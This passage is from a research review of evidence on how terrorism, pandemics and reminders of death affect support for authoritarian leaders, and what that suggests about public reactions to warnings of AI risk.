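Terrorist threat narrowed the gap between the groups, as Hetherington and Suhay would expect, while normative threat widened it, as Stenner would expect. The estimated effect of normative threat on left–right position was −0.486 + 0.877*P*, so people with *P* above about 0.55 moved right and people below that moved left. The average respondent's *P* was about 0.44, so normative threat could divide a country like Britain without moving its average to the right.

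The measure of normative threat is questionable, especially for that result. People with extreme views are far from both main parties. If those low in authoritarianism are mostly on the far left and those high in it are mostly on the far right, the two groups would seem to diverge even if nobody felt threatened. Stevens and Banducci found a similar pattern with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy, which makes the result more credible. But they didn't randomly assign people to feel threatened, so these are correlations.

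The effects of the bombing itself were small. Stevens and Banducci estimated that the bombing, through the two kinds of threat together, made people low in authoritarianism 1.6 percentage points more likely to consider the Conservative leader, Theresa May, the best prime minister, and people high in authoritarianism 0.5 points more likely. An additional test suggested that the bombing also reduced support for May in other ways. None of their seven main outcomes measured views on courts, elections or limits on a prime minister's power. Wanting to keep nuclear submarines, for example, counted as a move to the right, but it is not the same as wanting authoritarian government.

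### Powerlessness and political uncertainty

Another theory, compensatory control theory, holds that people who feel they can't control events look for reassurance that something else, such as God or a strong government, is in control. *Actual threat, perceived threat, and authoritarianism* describes this as one explanation for the link between threat and authoritarianism. It cites earlier research in which economic uncertainty made people prefer dominant leaders, mainly because they felt less in control.

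The social psychologist Immo Fritsche and colleagues developed group-based control theory, in which people who feel unable to affect their own lives regain control through their group. A nation or a movement can do what one person can't, so they begin to think of themselves more as members of the group and less as individuals. They then conform more closely to its norms, defend it more strongly and may turn against outsiders.

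The political effect depends partly on whether people believe their group can act. Researchers have varied this belief, called collective efficacy, in experiments on climate change. The effect also depends on the group's norms, so someone who thinks of their country mainly as a constitutional democracy might respond to powerlessness by defending its courts.

An ordinary person can do very little to influence how a company trains an AI model, so AI-risk messages could easily make people feel they lack control. Compensatory control theory predicts that this feeling increases support for a powerful government. Group-based control theory predicts that it strengthens attachment to whichever group seems capable of dealing with AI. That group could be the nation, but for someone who thinks the government is helpless, it might be a trade union or a protest movement.

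The best experimental evidence on powerlessness concerns anomie, the perception that a society's norms and leadership are breaking down, which is close to normative threat. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, describes research by Jasper Neerdaels and colleagues, who proposed a sequence:

1. People see society breaking down.
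2. They come to feel that they have no influence over politics.
3. Politics stops making sense to them.
4. They support authoritarian rule because it promises clarity and order.

In a 2006 survey of 1,504 Germans, the answers fitted this sequence, though the indirect link from anomie to authoritarianism was small. The researchers then ran three experiments with 846 Americans in total. In one, some participants read about a future United States with eroding morals and ineffective leaders, while others read about a cohesive country or architecture. Those who read about the breakdown felt more powerless and supported authoritarianism more. In another, imagining that they had no influence over government made people more uncertain about politics. In the last, political uncertainty increased support for a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles.

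Testing each link separately is much better than relying on the survey, because random assignment shows that each step can cause the next. But it doesn't show how much the first cause affects the final outcome. The description of a broken country also included bad leaders, so readers might ask for a stronger leader simply because they had read that the current ones were useless.

Many warnings that AI could kill everyone also include claims that companies are racing one another and that politicians don't understand the technology. In the theory of Neerdaels and colleagues, these claims are more likely than the danger itself to increase support for authoritarian rule, because they suggest social breakdown and the danger alone need not.

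People can also react differently to the same facts because they judge the danger differently. *Actual threat, perceived threat, and authoritarianism* reports an experiment in which 209 Italians imagined moving to a country where either 5% or 30% of people had reported a theft in the past year, then estimated their own chance of becoming a victim. The crime rate and their earlier RWA scores predicted these estimates about equally strongly. People who gave higher estimates then expressed more authoritarian attitudes and more support for rule by a strong leader or the military. The crime rate affected these views only through the estimates, and the effects were tiny. A difference of one standard deviation in the crime rate was linked to a difference of 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations in the views. The theories above concern perceived threat, and two people who read the same expert forecast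 about AI could likewise perceive very different levels of threat.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people control the dread that comes from knowing they will die by holding a worldview, such as a religion or nationalism, that gives life meaning and promises that something of them will last. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview and dislike its critics. It should also make them more drawn to a charismatic leader who proclaims their group's greatness.

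In *Deliver us from Evil*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004) found support for the prediction about leaders. Reminders of death made participants more favourable to President George W. Bush and to voting for him in the coming election, and less favourable to his opponent, John Kerry. Reminders of the September 11 attacks also increased support for Bush. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment, with three types of leader to vote for, in which a reminder of death raised votes for the charismatic leader from a handful to 31, an increase of almost 800%.

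Reminders of the attacks made people think about terrorism as well as their own death, and thoughts of terrorism alone could have helped Bush, who was campaigning as a wartime president. The experiments that mentioned only death avoid this problem, but other researchers have had great difficulty reproducing such effects.

*A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment and reports attempts to repeat it. Some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral topic, such as watching television. After a delay, they rate essays for and against their country. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will rate the patriotic essay more favourably.

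The largest test was Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 participants. The estimated effect of reminders of death was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data were compatible with no effect and a large one was very unlikely. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis under many assumptions and choices of which data to include. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. The Many Labs researchers acknowledged that reminders of death might still matter in certain political climates or during a catastrophe.

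*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* is more relevant to authoritarian preferences, because one of its experiments included questions about democratic values. The participants in that experiment were all Norwegian, and there were only 101 of them, so it could have missed a modest effect. A second experiment, with 784 Americans, also failed to reproduce the usual result on patriotism.

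The *Registered Replication Report* (2025), with 3,447 participants in 11 countries, confirmed one part of the theory, that researchers can prompt people to think about death. It is doubtful whether those thoughts then affect people's politics. None of these projects repeated the experiments on Bush, so they don't directly refute those experiments, but they leave much less reason to trust their results.

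Terror management theory gives no clear prediction about warnings of human extinction. Such warnings remind people of death, but extinction would also destroy the nations and faiths that are supposed to console them. Given this and the failed replications, the theory is a weak reason to expect AI-risk messages to increase support for strong leaders.

### Fear, anger and someone to blame

Fear and anger can lead to opposite demands. Studying the aftermath of September 11, Huddy and colleagues argued that anxiety makes people averse to risk, while perceiving a threat from an enemy makes them want to retaliate. This would explain why the most anxious Americans were less keen on military action, which was risky.

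Handing power to an unchecked leader is also risky. People who are anxious about AI may therefore prefer options that seem cautious, such as testing models or slowing development, and distrust a leader who promises to take care of everything. But if parliament looks incapable, a strong leader can seem like the safe choice. Anxiety could push people either way, so an increase in it doesn't by itself show that they want authoritarian rule.

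To be angry, people need someone to blame. After a terrorist attack, they can blame the attackers, and some blame an entire religion or nationality. The company that built a runaway AI system would be easier to punish than the system itself. Anger about AI might therefore lead people to demand prosecutions, heavy fines or public ownership, all of which a government can pursue through ordinary law. These demands would become authoritarian if people wanted the government to punish executives without a fair trial.

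### A strong leader as a means to an end

*A Causal Map Framework to Explain Support for Strong Leaders in Politics* (Rigoli, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on fear. It proposes that some people who dislike strong leaders support one because they think the situation requires it. They believe that a strong leader will unite the community, that unity will solve the problem, and that failing to solve it would be very harmful. Rigoli's example is the Roman Republic, which normally divided power between officials but allowed the Senate to appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis.

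Rigoli turns this into a model in which a person imagines that the community has escaped all harm and asks which kind of leader made that more likely. In the standard version, the chance of unity is 0.8 under a strong leader and 0.2 under a weak one. The community solves its problem with a probability of 0.8 if it is united and 0.2 if it isn't. The chance of success is then:

- under a strong leader, (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68;
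- under a weak leader, (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32.

People keep their original preference if failure would do no harm, but these numbers have their full effect if failure would be catastrophic. In that case, someone who begins with a 40% inclination toward a strong leader ends at (0.4 × 0.68) ÷ (0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.32) ≈ 59%, and so supports one. Someone who begins at 20% ends at about 35% and still doesn't support one.

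Once failure is bad enough, making it worse has almost no further effect, so a warning that AI could cause extinction would produce little more support for a strong leader than a warning of some lesser disaster. Beliefs about what strong leaders achieve matter more. If the chance of unity were 0.55 under a strong leader and 0.45 under a weak one, the person who began at 40% would end at only about 43%, however terrible the catastrophe.

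Rigoli tested the three links in three experiments, each with 100 British participants. Participants rated a decision by the citizens of an imaginary country to give their president absolute power, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In the experiment on the severity of a disaster, the average rating rose from about 1.8 when the disaster killed a handful of people to 2.4 when it killed 10,000, but most participants still didn't call the decision good.

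Telling participants that the president had united the country during a war, pandemic or tsunami produced an average rating of about 3.7, compared with 2.8 when the president had let everyone act independently. Saying in advance that the country needed unity to meet its challenges had a smaller effect, raising the average from 2.05 to 2.37. The effects were similar on the left and right.

These results support the model's general idea, but participants saw both versions of each scenario and could easily have guessed what the experiment was about. Rigoli also did not preregister the studies by recording the predictions and analyses in advance. Finally, Bamboolia is imaginary, and people may be more willing to let a fictional president rule alone than to give the same power to a politician they know.

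For AI, the model predicts that support for a strong leader will depend on whether people think one would help. Two people could be equally worried about extinction and still disagree about this. One might want a president who could force every AI company to stop at once, while the other might expect that president to race ahead for military advantage or use AI against opponents.

### What kind of threat AI is

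AI may not feel like a personal threat to most people, even when they accept that it could kill them. After the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London, people who lived closer to either city were more likely to name terrorism as Britain's main problem, but nobody lives closer than anyone else to a future AI catastrophe. Losing a job to AI is easier to picture, so a warning about unemployment could feel more personal than one about extinction. To the extent that AI feels personal, on Stevens and Banducci's account, people low in authoritarianism will change most.

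People also have reasons to see AI as a normative threat. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and many trust neither party to handle AI well. People who value conformity might also worry that chatbots are changing how children learn about right and wrong. These concerns could activate an authoritarian predisposition even in someone who thinks extinction is science fiction. Politicians can reassure such people by agreeing on a response, but could alarm them by fighting publicly over who failed to control the companies.

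AI differs from most of the threats in this research because well-known American companies, subject to American law, are developing it. Americans who fear these companies therefore have a domestic target for their hostility. That may weaken the link between threat and hostility to foreigners, unless politicians present AI mainly as a contest with China. Fear of these companies could also strengthen support for checks on power, because people who object to a few executives making decisions for everyone have a similar reason to object to a president doing so.

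Many people may see AI as a serious technical problem, like an unsafe type of aircraft, rather than as a personal or normative threat. The COVID-19 pandemic shows that even a deadly danger need not activate authoritarian predispositions. In several countries, people high in authoritarianism were no more supportive of strict public-health measures than others, and some downplayed the danger. If they respond to AI in the same way, warnings about it could increase support for safety rules without increasing support for authoritarian government.

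## How much threat moves political attitudes on average

The theories disagree about who reacts to threat, but all of them predict that some people do. Researchers have looked for such reactions in many studies, and others have combined these in meta-analyses, which average the results and examine why they differ. The fullest meta-analysis on a single threat is Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*. It combines 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, which covered more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries between 1985 and 2020.

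Godefroidt converted each estimate to a correlation and sorted the estimates into three types of outcome. Outgroup hostility means negative attitudes toward people respondents see as outside their own group, such as immigrants. A rally effect is a rise in support for the nation or its leaders during a crisis. Conservative shift is a much looser category, which includes right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scores, support for military retaliation, votes for far-right parties and a preference for security over civil liberties.

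The average correlation with terrorism was 0.126 for outgroup hostility, 0.131 for conservative shift and 0.090 for rally effects. All three are small but clearly above zero. Within the conservative shift, the correlation was 0.170 for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), 0.164 for favouring security at the expense of liberties, and 0.105 for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. It was 0.004 for a leftover category that included views on environmental policy and on aid for terrorism victims. So terrorism correlated most strongly with the attitudes closest to authoritarian preferences.

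### What a correlation of 0.13 amounts to

Terrorism and conservative attitudes share less than 2% of their variation (the correlation of 0.131, squared, is 0.017). Godefroidt translates the averages into a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, terrorism would move someone who feels neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to 43, and someone who feels neutral about the Republican Party from 50 to 57.

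The 7-point difference is between people who were exposed to terrorism and people who weren't. If the two groups are equal in size, *r* = 0.126 means a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The standard deviation of Americans' answers in 2016 was about 27 points on both thermometers, and 0.25 × 27 ≈ 7. In a survey that measured worry on a scale, someone one standard deviation more worried than average would be only 0.126 × 27 ≈ 3.4 points colder toward illegal immigrants.

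A statistically small average shift in attitudes can still matter politically, because it can have a larger effect on the share of people with extreme views. Suppose that 15% of people firmly prefer a strong leader to democracy, as in the survey by Wintemute and colleagues, and that the attitudes behind their answers follow a bell curve. If a threat moved everyone by 0.26 standard deviations, the equivalent of *r* = 0.131, the share would rise to about 22%. Nobody has observed such a rise, and the theories in the previous section give reasons to doubt that everyone moves equally.

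Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an average-sized effect, Godefroidt recommends at least 493 participants for a study of outgroup hostility, 453 for conservative shift and 967 for rally effects. The median study had 313. A study that is too small often misses a real effect and tends to exaggerate the size of any it finds. Journals may then publish the exaggerated results and not the rest. Godefroidt found little sign of this publication bias except in the research on rally effects.

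### How a study's design changes the answer

The averages combine surveys of worried people, experiments, and polls that happened to be under way when an attack took place. The table shows how the correlations differ by type of study. An asterisk marks an average that is not reliably different from zero.

| Studies in Godefroidt's meta-analysis | Outgroup hostility | Conservative shift |
|---|---|---|
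| All studies | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Correlational studies | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Exposure to a specific act of violence | 0.044* | 0.072 |
| Attitudes measured straight away | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| Attitudes measured at least a day later | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| Islamist terrorism | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| Other terrorism | 0.056* | 0.076 |

For outgroup hostility, correlational studies found an effect size of 0.167, while experiments found only 0.090. A likely reason is that some people who already dislike outsiders also worry more about terrorism, which raises the correlation even if attacks don't change their attitudes. Weak laboratory materials, such as news clippings, can't explain much of the gap, because studies that used real attacks or followed people over time found 0.089, almost the same as the experiments. The choice of participants may explain some of it, because experimenters often rely on students,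 and student samples gave 0.057, compared with 0.151 for samples of the general population.

How researchers measured exposure to terrorism made at least as much difference. Studies of a specific act of violence, which either showed people a report of it or compared answers before and after it, found a conservative shift of 0.072. Studies that asked how threatened people felt found 0.158, and those that asked about emotions found 0.178. *Differentiating threat perception worry and issue salience* reports that perceived threat and worry have similar links with ideology, but that researchers often overstate the link when they ask which issues matter most. Stevens and Banducci used that kind of question to measure terrorist threat in Britain, so some of their estimates may be too high.

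The smaller effects after a day's delay suggest that reactions fade, but the delayed studies differed from the others in more than timing, and for the conservative shift the difference in effect size narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 7% of the studies followed attitudes over time. It is still unclear how long the average reaction lasts, even after two decades of research on September 11 and later attacks.

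### Which terrorists, and in which country

About 61% of Godefroidt's estimates concern Islamist terrorism and 2% concern the extreme right. Non-Islamist terrorism had weaker links with conservative attitudes and no reliable link with outgroup hostility or rallying. Godefroidt suggests that people may be reacting less to violence itself than to violence by members of particular outgroups, often ones with low status. Consistent with this, the correlation between terrorism and hostility towards a group was 0.153 when the group was closely associated with the attackers, as Muslims are with Islamist organisations in many people's minds. It was 0.104 when the association was looser, as between refugees and Islamist attacks, and 0.087 when there was none, so some hostility spills over onto people with no connection to the attack.

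Outgroup hostility was about twice as strongly linked to terrorism in the United States (0.164) and Israel (0.160) as elsewhere (0.084). The conservative shift didn't differ reliably by country. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside the West and Israel, and none was in Iraq or Afghanistan, where terrorism has killed far more people.

Rally effects depended most on time and place. The average effect was 0.224 in studies that referred to September 11 and 0.061 in the rest. It was 0.155 in American studies and 0.004 in Israeli ones. Rallying was especially strong around President Bush. The overall average of 0.090 is therefore a poor forecast of the rally effect in the next crisis, because it combines one large reaction with many small ones.

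Similarly, Peri, Rees and Smith (2020), in *Terrorism, Political Opinions, and Election Outcomes*, studied terrorist attacks across many European countries and found little evidence that they systematically changed attitudes toward immigrants or trust in government. However, nationalist parties won a larger share of the vote after international attacks. An attack could have that effect without changing anyone's opinion of immigrants if it made immigration matter more to how people voted.

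### Threats to society and private fears

Onraet, van Hiel and colleagues (2012), in *Internal and external threat in relationship with right-wing attitudes*, combined 109 samples, with 22,086 participants in total, to test whether threats to society and private threats relate to political attitudes in the same way. Threats to society, such as crime, terrorism or economic crisis, correlated with right-wing attitudes at 0.35. Private threats, which were general anxiety, fear of death and fear of exams, correlated at 0.22. Adjusting for unpublished studies lowered the correlation for threats to society to 0.28.

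Onraet and colleagues found a much sharper contrast in their own survey of 800 Dutch adults. Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) correlated at 0.66 with perceived threat to society and at 0.09 with private threat. When they held threat to society constant, people with more private anxiety scored slightly lower on RWA.

A correlation of 0.66 is very large for this field, and the questions probably account for part of it. One threat item described society as becoming "more lawless and bestial" every day. Agreeing with that already expresses much of the outlook the RWA scale is designed to detect. Other items asked whether immigrants have different values. The survey shows convincingly that authoritarian people see their society as in danger, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if someone warned them of a new danger.

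The measures of private threat also mostly captured temperament, such as how nervous a person generally is. Fear of losing a job counted as a threat to society, although it is a personal threat by the definition used earlier. General nervousness may have little to do with authoritarianism, but a specific danger to someone's life or livelihood could still affect their politics.

In *The Politics of Fear*, Jost, Stern and colleagues (2017) criticised dividing threats into private and social, partly because a terrorist attack may influence people by making them afraid of dying. They also objected to counting dogmatism and ethnocentrism as right-wing attitudes. Their own meta-analysis covered 134 samples and 369,525 people in 16 countries, and focused on fairly intense fears.

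| Type of fear or threat | Average correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|
| Fear of death, as a personal trait | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Experimental reminders of death | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Feeling that the world is threatening | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Exposure to threatening events | 0.07 to 0.14 |

The ranges reflect different ways of averaging. The lowest figure for the feeling that the world is threatening comes from an average weighted most heavily towards a huge international dataset that, according to Jost and colleagues, measured the need for security badly. Leaving it out raised the weighted average from 0.12 to 0.23, and correcting for missing studies brought it down to 0.18. The result for reminders of death predates the large replications described in the previous section, so it deserves less confidence than the others.

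The last two rows show the same pattern Godefroidt found, but across a much wider range of threats. People who feel threatened are noticeably more conservative than those who don't, while people who have been through a threatening event are only slightly more conservative than those who haven't. Jost and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.48 in four studies that compared whole populations, such as American states. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual differences that keep correlations between individuals' answers low.

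Jost and colleagues conclude that fear gives conservatives a modest political advantage. But in a survey they also report, 1,287 Americans rated their fear of 73 things, and ideology was related to only 12 of the ratings. Conservatives were more afraid of seven, including terrorist attacks, illegal immigration and government surveillance. Liberals were more afraid of climate change, pollution, overpopulation, police brutality and growing old. The average effect of threat on political attitudes might therefore be rather different if researchers had spent twenty years studying pollution instead of terrorism.

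### When the threat isn't terrorism

The best evidence on this point is *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, by Mark Brandt and colleagues, which tested the links between six threats and five political beliefs among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Of the 30 pairs, threat was linked to right-wing beliefs in six and to left-wing beliefs in nine. In the other 15, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

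Some of the pattern is intuitive. People worried about war and terrorism held more right-wing cultural views, and those who reported police interference and racism in their neighbourhood held more left-wing ones. People who went without food, medicine or cash were more likely to want equal incomes. But worry about violence also went with support for government ownership of industry, which is usually a left-wing position.

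The association also varied by country. On scales from 0 to 1, Americans who worried most about war or terrorism placed themselves 0.13 further to the right than those who worried least. In Kazakhstan, those who worried most placed themselves 0.10 further to the left. Even in the United States, worry about each of the other five threats was associated with being slightly further left. About three-quarters of the data in Jost's meta-analysis came from the United States, so its averages mostly describe that country.

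This need not contradict Conway's finding, from the same survey series, that threatened people were more likely to support autocratic rule, because the two studies measured different things. A person can want both an autocratic leader and higher taxes on the rich. Threat may be linked fairly consistently to autocratic preferences but not to left-wing or right-wing views. If so, the many studies of "conservative shift" are unreliable evidence for or against a link between threat and authoritarian preferences.

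Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, came closer to testing causation by following 11,189 Dutch people between 2007 and 2023 and using repeated surveys of 9,040 Americans. They found minimal evidence that unemployment, immigration, racial diversity, violent crime or COVID-19 pushed people to the right. One weakness is that the Dutch analysis used national figures for crime and unemployment, and few people know whether the murder rate rose last year. But people did notice the pandemic, and it produced no general move to the right either.

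Threat can also move people to the left. Cassario and Brandt describe research by Eadeh and Chang in which people became more liberal after reading about climate change or corporate misconduct, threats they thought liberal policies handled better.

The shift is also narrow when it occurs. *Does Threat Exposure Increase Conservatism?* reports four experiments with 3,872 people. The experiments varied the type of threat and measured 26 outcomes, including RWA. Only Islamist terrorism had reliable effects, and it increased support for conservative policies on terrorism without making people more conservative in general. Godefroidt's 0.170 for RWA pools every kind of study, so these experiments give good reason to suspect that much of it reflects which people feel threatened rather than how threat changes them. They also count against Winter and colleagues' smaller experiment.

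Fear may not be the main cause even of the narrow shift. In three experiments with 2,395 people, *An anger based framework for understanding terrorism driven shift* (2025) found that anger played the primary role. Most of the studies in Godefroidt's meta-analysis measured neither emotion, so their results can't show that fear is what changes people's politics. But the data do include 146 estimates based on fear and 111 based on anger, so WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* goes too far in saying that earlier research had not measured emotion to check whether fear was responsible.

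### What carries over to AI

None of these meta-analyses included warnings about AI, but their lesson about method is the most likely to carry over. If a poll finds that people who worry about AI are also more authoritarian, the correlation will probably overstate the effect of a warning, as it seems to for terrorism. A more sensible starting guess is the effect of 0.072 that Godefroidt found for conservative shift after exposure to specific acts of violence. That is about 0.14 standard deviations, which in the earlier illustration would raise firm support for a strong leader from 15% to about 19%. Even this may be too high for AI, because the estimate comes mostly from studies of Islamist terrorism.

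An experiment on AI would need to be large. Detecting an effect half the size of Godefroidt's average for conservative shift would take more than 1,800 participants, about four times as many as an experiment with the same chance of detecting the full average. A null result from 300 people would provide almost no reassurance that the effect is absent.

The reaction to threats from AI is probably narrow too. People who read about terrorism want tougher policies on terrorism, so people who read about dangerous AI should mainly want tougher policies on AI. Whether those policies are intrusive or illiberal would then depend largely on what politicians propose.

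The findings on outgroup hostility apply less well to AI, because hostility was strongest when people could link the attackers to a particular group. A warning about reckless companies is more like the articles on corporate misconduct that moved readers to the left. Worry about AI is also now more common among American liberals than conservatives, which makes it more like worry about climate change than worry about terrorism.

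There is even less reason to expect warnings about AI to produce a rally effect. September 11 was a sudden attack by foreigners, and the country's leaders united in response, whereas most warnings about AI describe something that hasn't happened yet and that leaders disagree about. A disaster caused by AI could produce a rally effect, particularly if a hostile government were behind it.

The terrorism studies offer almost no guidance on how people respond to a threat as large as catastrophic AI, or to one they hear about repeatedly. Even the worst terrorist attack leaves nearly everyone alive. A bombing is also over in a day, and researchers usually measure its effects within weeks, but the public may hear warnings about AI for decades. People could get used to the warnings, or small effects could accumulate. So few studies follow people over time that there is little basis for saying which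 is more likely.

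## Support for strong leaders and fewer checks on the executive

The COVID-19 pandemic is in some ways a better guide than terrorism to how people might react to the threat of AI, because it killed millions of people, lasted years and had no human enemy. It also made people unusually likely to tell pollsters they wanted strong leadership, but that phrase can mean several things.

Someone who wants strong leadership in a crisis may approve of the current leader, trust public institutions to cope, want experts to make more of the decisions, or want to free the executive (the president or prime minister and the officials under them) from the control of parliament and the courts. Only the last of these is plainly authoritarian. A voter can admire a prime minister's handling of an epidemic and still want parliament to question her every week. Studies of rally effects mostly measure approval and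 trust, so the small average effect that Godefroidt found for terrorism is weak evidence about support for unchecked power.

Deference to experts, or technocracy, is harder to classify. Ministers who listen to epidemiologists still make the decisions, but transferring decisions from elected politicians to unelected experts would take power away from voters. The usual survey question is about "having experts, not the government, make decisions", which describes such a transfer, though some respondents probably just want ministers to take advice. Conway's 59-country study counted support for rule by experts as autocratic, so some of the link it found between threat and autocratic preferences could come from people who would welcome more scientists in government but strongly object to a general there.

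### Satisfaction with government

In Britain, fear of COVID-19 was associated with greater satisfaction with democracy. Foa and Welzel (2023), in *Existential insecurity and deference to authority*, analysed a YouGov poll that asked a representative sample every week, from November 2019 to January 2021, about their recent feelings and their satisfaction with how democracy worked. Satisfaction rose steeply as deaths climbed in spring 2020, fell over the summer and rose again with the next wave. While deaths were high, people who had recently felt scared or stressed tended to be more satisfied than others. When deaths were low, that link disappeared or reversed.

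Foa and Welzel interpret the rise in satisfaction with democracy as deference to authority, because people who can't solve a crisis alone put their hopes in institutions. That may be right, but people satisfied with democracy have little reason to want it replaced. In separate annual surveys that Foa and Welzel also analysed, British support for a leader who ignores parliament and elections fell at the start of the pandemic, so it would have been wrong to treat the rise in satisfaction as a sign of growing authoritarianism.

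Dissatisfaction could be more dangerous, since people who think their elected leaders have failed might look for another kind of leader. Becher, Longuet-Marx and colleagues tested this in *Government Performance and Democracy* with about 22,500 people in 12 countries in July 2020. Everyone read one message about the Covid-19 pandemic and one about the economy. The researchers randomly varied whether each message was reassuring or alarming and whether it mentioned the government. One reassuring British message compared the death toll with that of the much deadlier 1918 flu. An alarming one reported that many observers blamed the government for taking too long to provide tests and masks. The researchers then used only the differences in opinion caused by the messages, which removes the influence of people's earlier politics.

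In an experiment that used messages to change people's satisfaction with their head of government, a one-point fall in that satisfaction lowered satisfaction with democracy by about half a point. It did not reliably increase support for non-democratic rule, although a simple correlation linked lower satisfaction with the leader to greater support for such rule. The experiment could have missed a modest effect on support for autocracy because the messages barely changed opinions of leaders. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings were only 0.04 higher after the most favourable pair of messages than after the least favourable pair.

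People can also lose trust in a government while wanting it to be harsher. Amat's *Pandemic, Health and Democracy* describes Spanish surveys from the first half of 2020 in which people with an infected relative or friend trusted the government less than others did, but leaned more towards an authoritarian response to the virus. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to use either high or low trust in government as a proxy for authoritarian preferences.

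### Experts and strong leaders in Spain

The longest record of attitudes during the pandemic comes from Spain. For *Pandemics meet democracy*, Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2025) ran eight online surveys of 773 to 2,198 people between January 2020, before the outbreak reached Europe, and January 2024. To measure attitudes to technocracy, they compared the same people's answers across rounds, so that changes in who took part would not distort the trend.

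Support for technocracy averaged 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 in January 2020. It rose by 0.3 points in March, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was still 0.2 points above its January level four years later. This average combines three questions whose results differed a good deal, as Amat, Arenas and colleagues report in the *Supporting information for "Pandemics meet democracy"*. Willingness to vote for a party that has managed public affairs well, even without sharing its ideas, rose by 0.45 points, and nearly all of that gain lasted. Agreement that experts should decide policy instead of politicians rose by 0.29 points, and a little over half of that gain lasted. Agreement that politicians should put aside their programmes and treat problems as technical ones ended close to its January level.

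The most durable change was therefore that people cared more about competence, which voters can act on at an ordinary election. But competence partly displaced honesty as a priority. The share of people who ranked honesty as the most important quality in a politician fell from 55% to 45% when the pandemic began, and was still only 48% in 2024. Voters who care less about honesty may be slower to punish a leader who breaks the rules.

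In an experiment repeated in every round from March 2020, Amat and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a question about the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism. They asked how far the person agreed that, to tackle such a challenge, "we need to unite around a strong leader". The table shows the average agreement implied by their estimates, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Date | Coronavirus | Climate change | Terrorism |
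|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| November 2020 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| March 2021 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| September 2021 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| November 2022 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| January 2024 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

During the first lockdown, people agreed more that the coronavirus justified a strong leader than that climate change or terrorism did, by 0.6 to 0.7 points. That gap had gone by September 2021, and later agreement was lowest for the coronavirus. Agreement was also unusually high for climate change and terrorism in March 2020, so the emergency may have affected how people thought about other dangers. But the researchers had not asked this question before the outbreak, so nobody knows how much agreement rose when it began.

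The wording is also mild, since people can unite around a strong leader while keeping every check on that leader's power. Winston Churchill, for example, faced votes on his leadership in the House of Commons in the middle of the Second World War.

### A leader who ignores parliament

The annual surveys in Foa and Welzel asked more bluntly about a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". They covered eight Western democracies, and Foa and Welzel combined them with data going back to 1995. On average, support for such a leader rose from 26.1% in the year before the pandemic to 32.7% in its first year and 32.8% in its second. Support for rule by experts rose from 52.0% to 59.5% and then fell to 58.4%.

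Foa and Welzel provide the best evidence that the pandemic increased support for unchecked power, but it is not very strong. After adjusting for economic growth, populist governments and other influences, they estimated that support for a strong leader rose by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, but none of these estimates was statistically significant by the usual standard. The increase in support for rule by experts was larger and more reliable. In Germany and Sweden, as in Britain, support for rule by experts rose while support for an autocrat fell.

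The average also gives populous countries more weight, so a change in the United States affects it far more than an equal change in Sweden. Americans went through a bitter presidential election in 2020 as well as a pandemic, and their answers to questions about strong leaders can depend on who is president. Comparing surveys from before and after the outbreak can't separate these causes.

### Are frightened people more willing to remove checks?

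People who perceived a greater risk from COVID-19 were more likely to want stronger leadership and accept martial law, but the links were tiny. For *Sociopolitical consequences of COVID-19 in the Americas, Europe, and Asia*, Pizarro, Cakal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,364 people in 17 countries between April and July 2020. People who were one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.09 standard deviations higher in desire for stronger leadership and 0.06 higher in agreement with martial law. The researchers recruited people through social media and academic networks, and two-thirds of the respondents were women, so the sample doesn't represent the countries' populations.

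In the survey, support for a strong leader and support for martial law also followed different patterns. People who thought their country's leadership had broken down were more likely to want a strong leader, but slightly less likely to accept martial law. People high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) wanted stronger leadership however much risk they perceived, while those low in it wanted it mainly when they perceived a high risk, as Hetherington and colleagues would expect. Few people supported martial law, and perceived risk made more difference to that support among those high in RWA, as Stenner would expect.

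A threat might therefore lead new people to support mild measures while making those already predisposed to authoritarianism want harsher ones. This one survey is weak evidence, however, because it measured right-wing authoritarianism with only two statements. One was that society needs a tougher government and stricter laws, which is very close to what the researchers were trying to predict.

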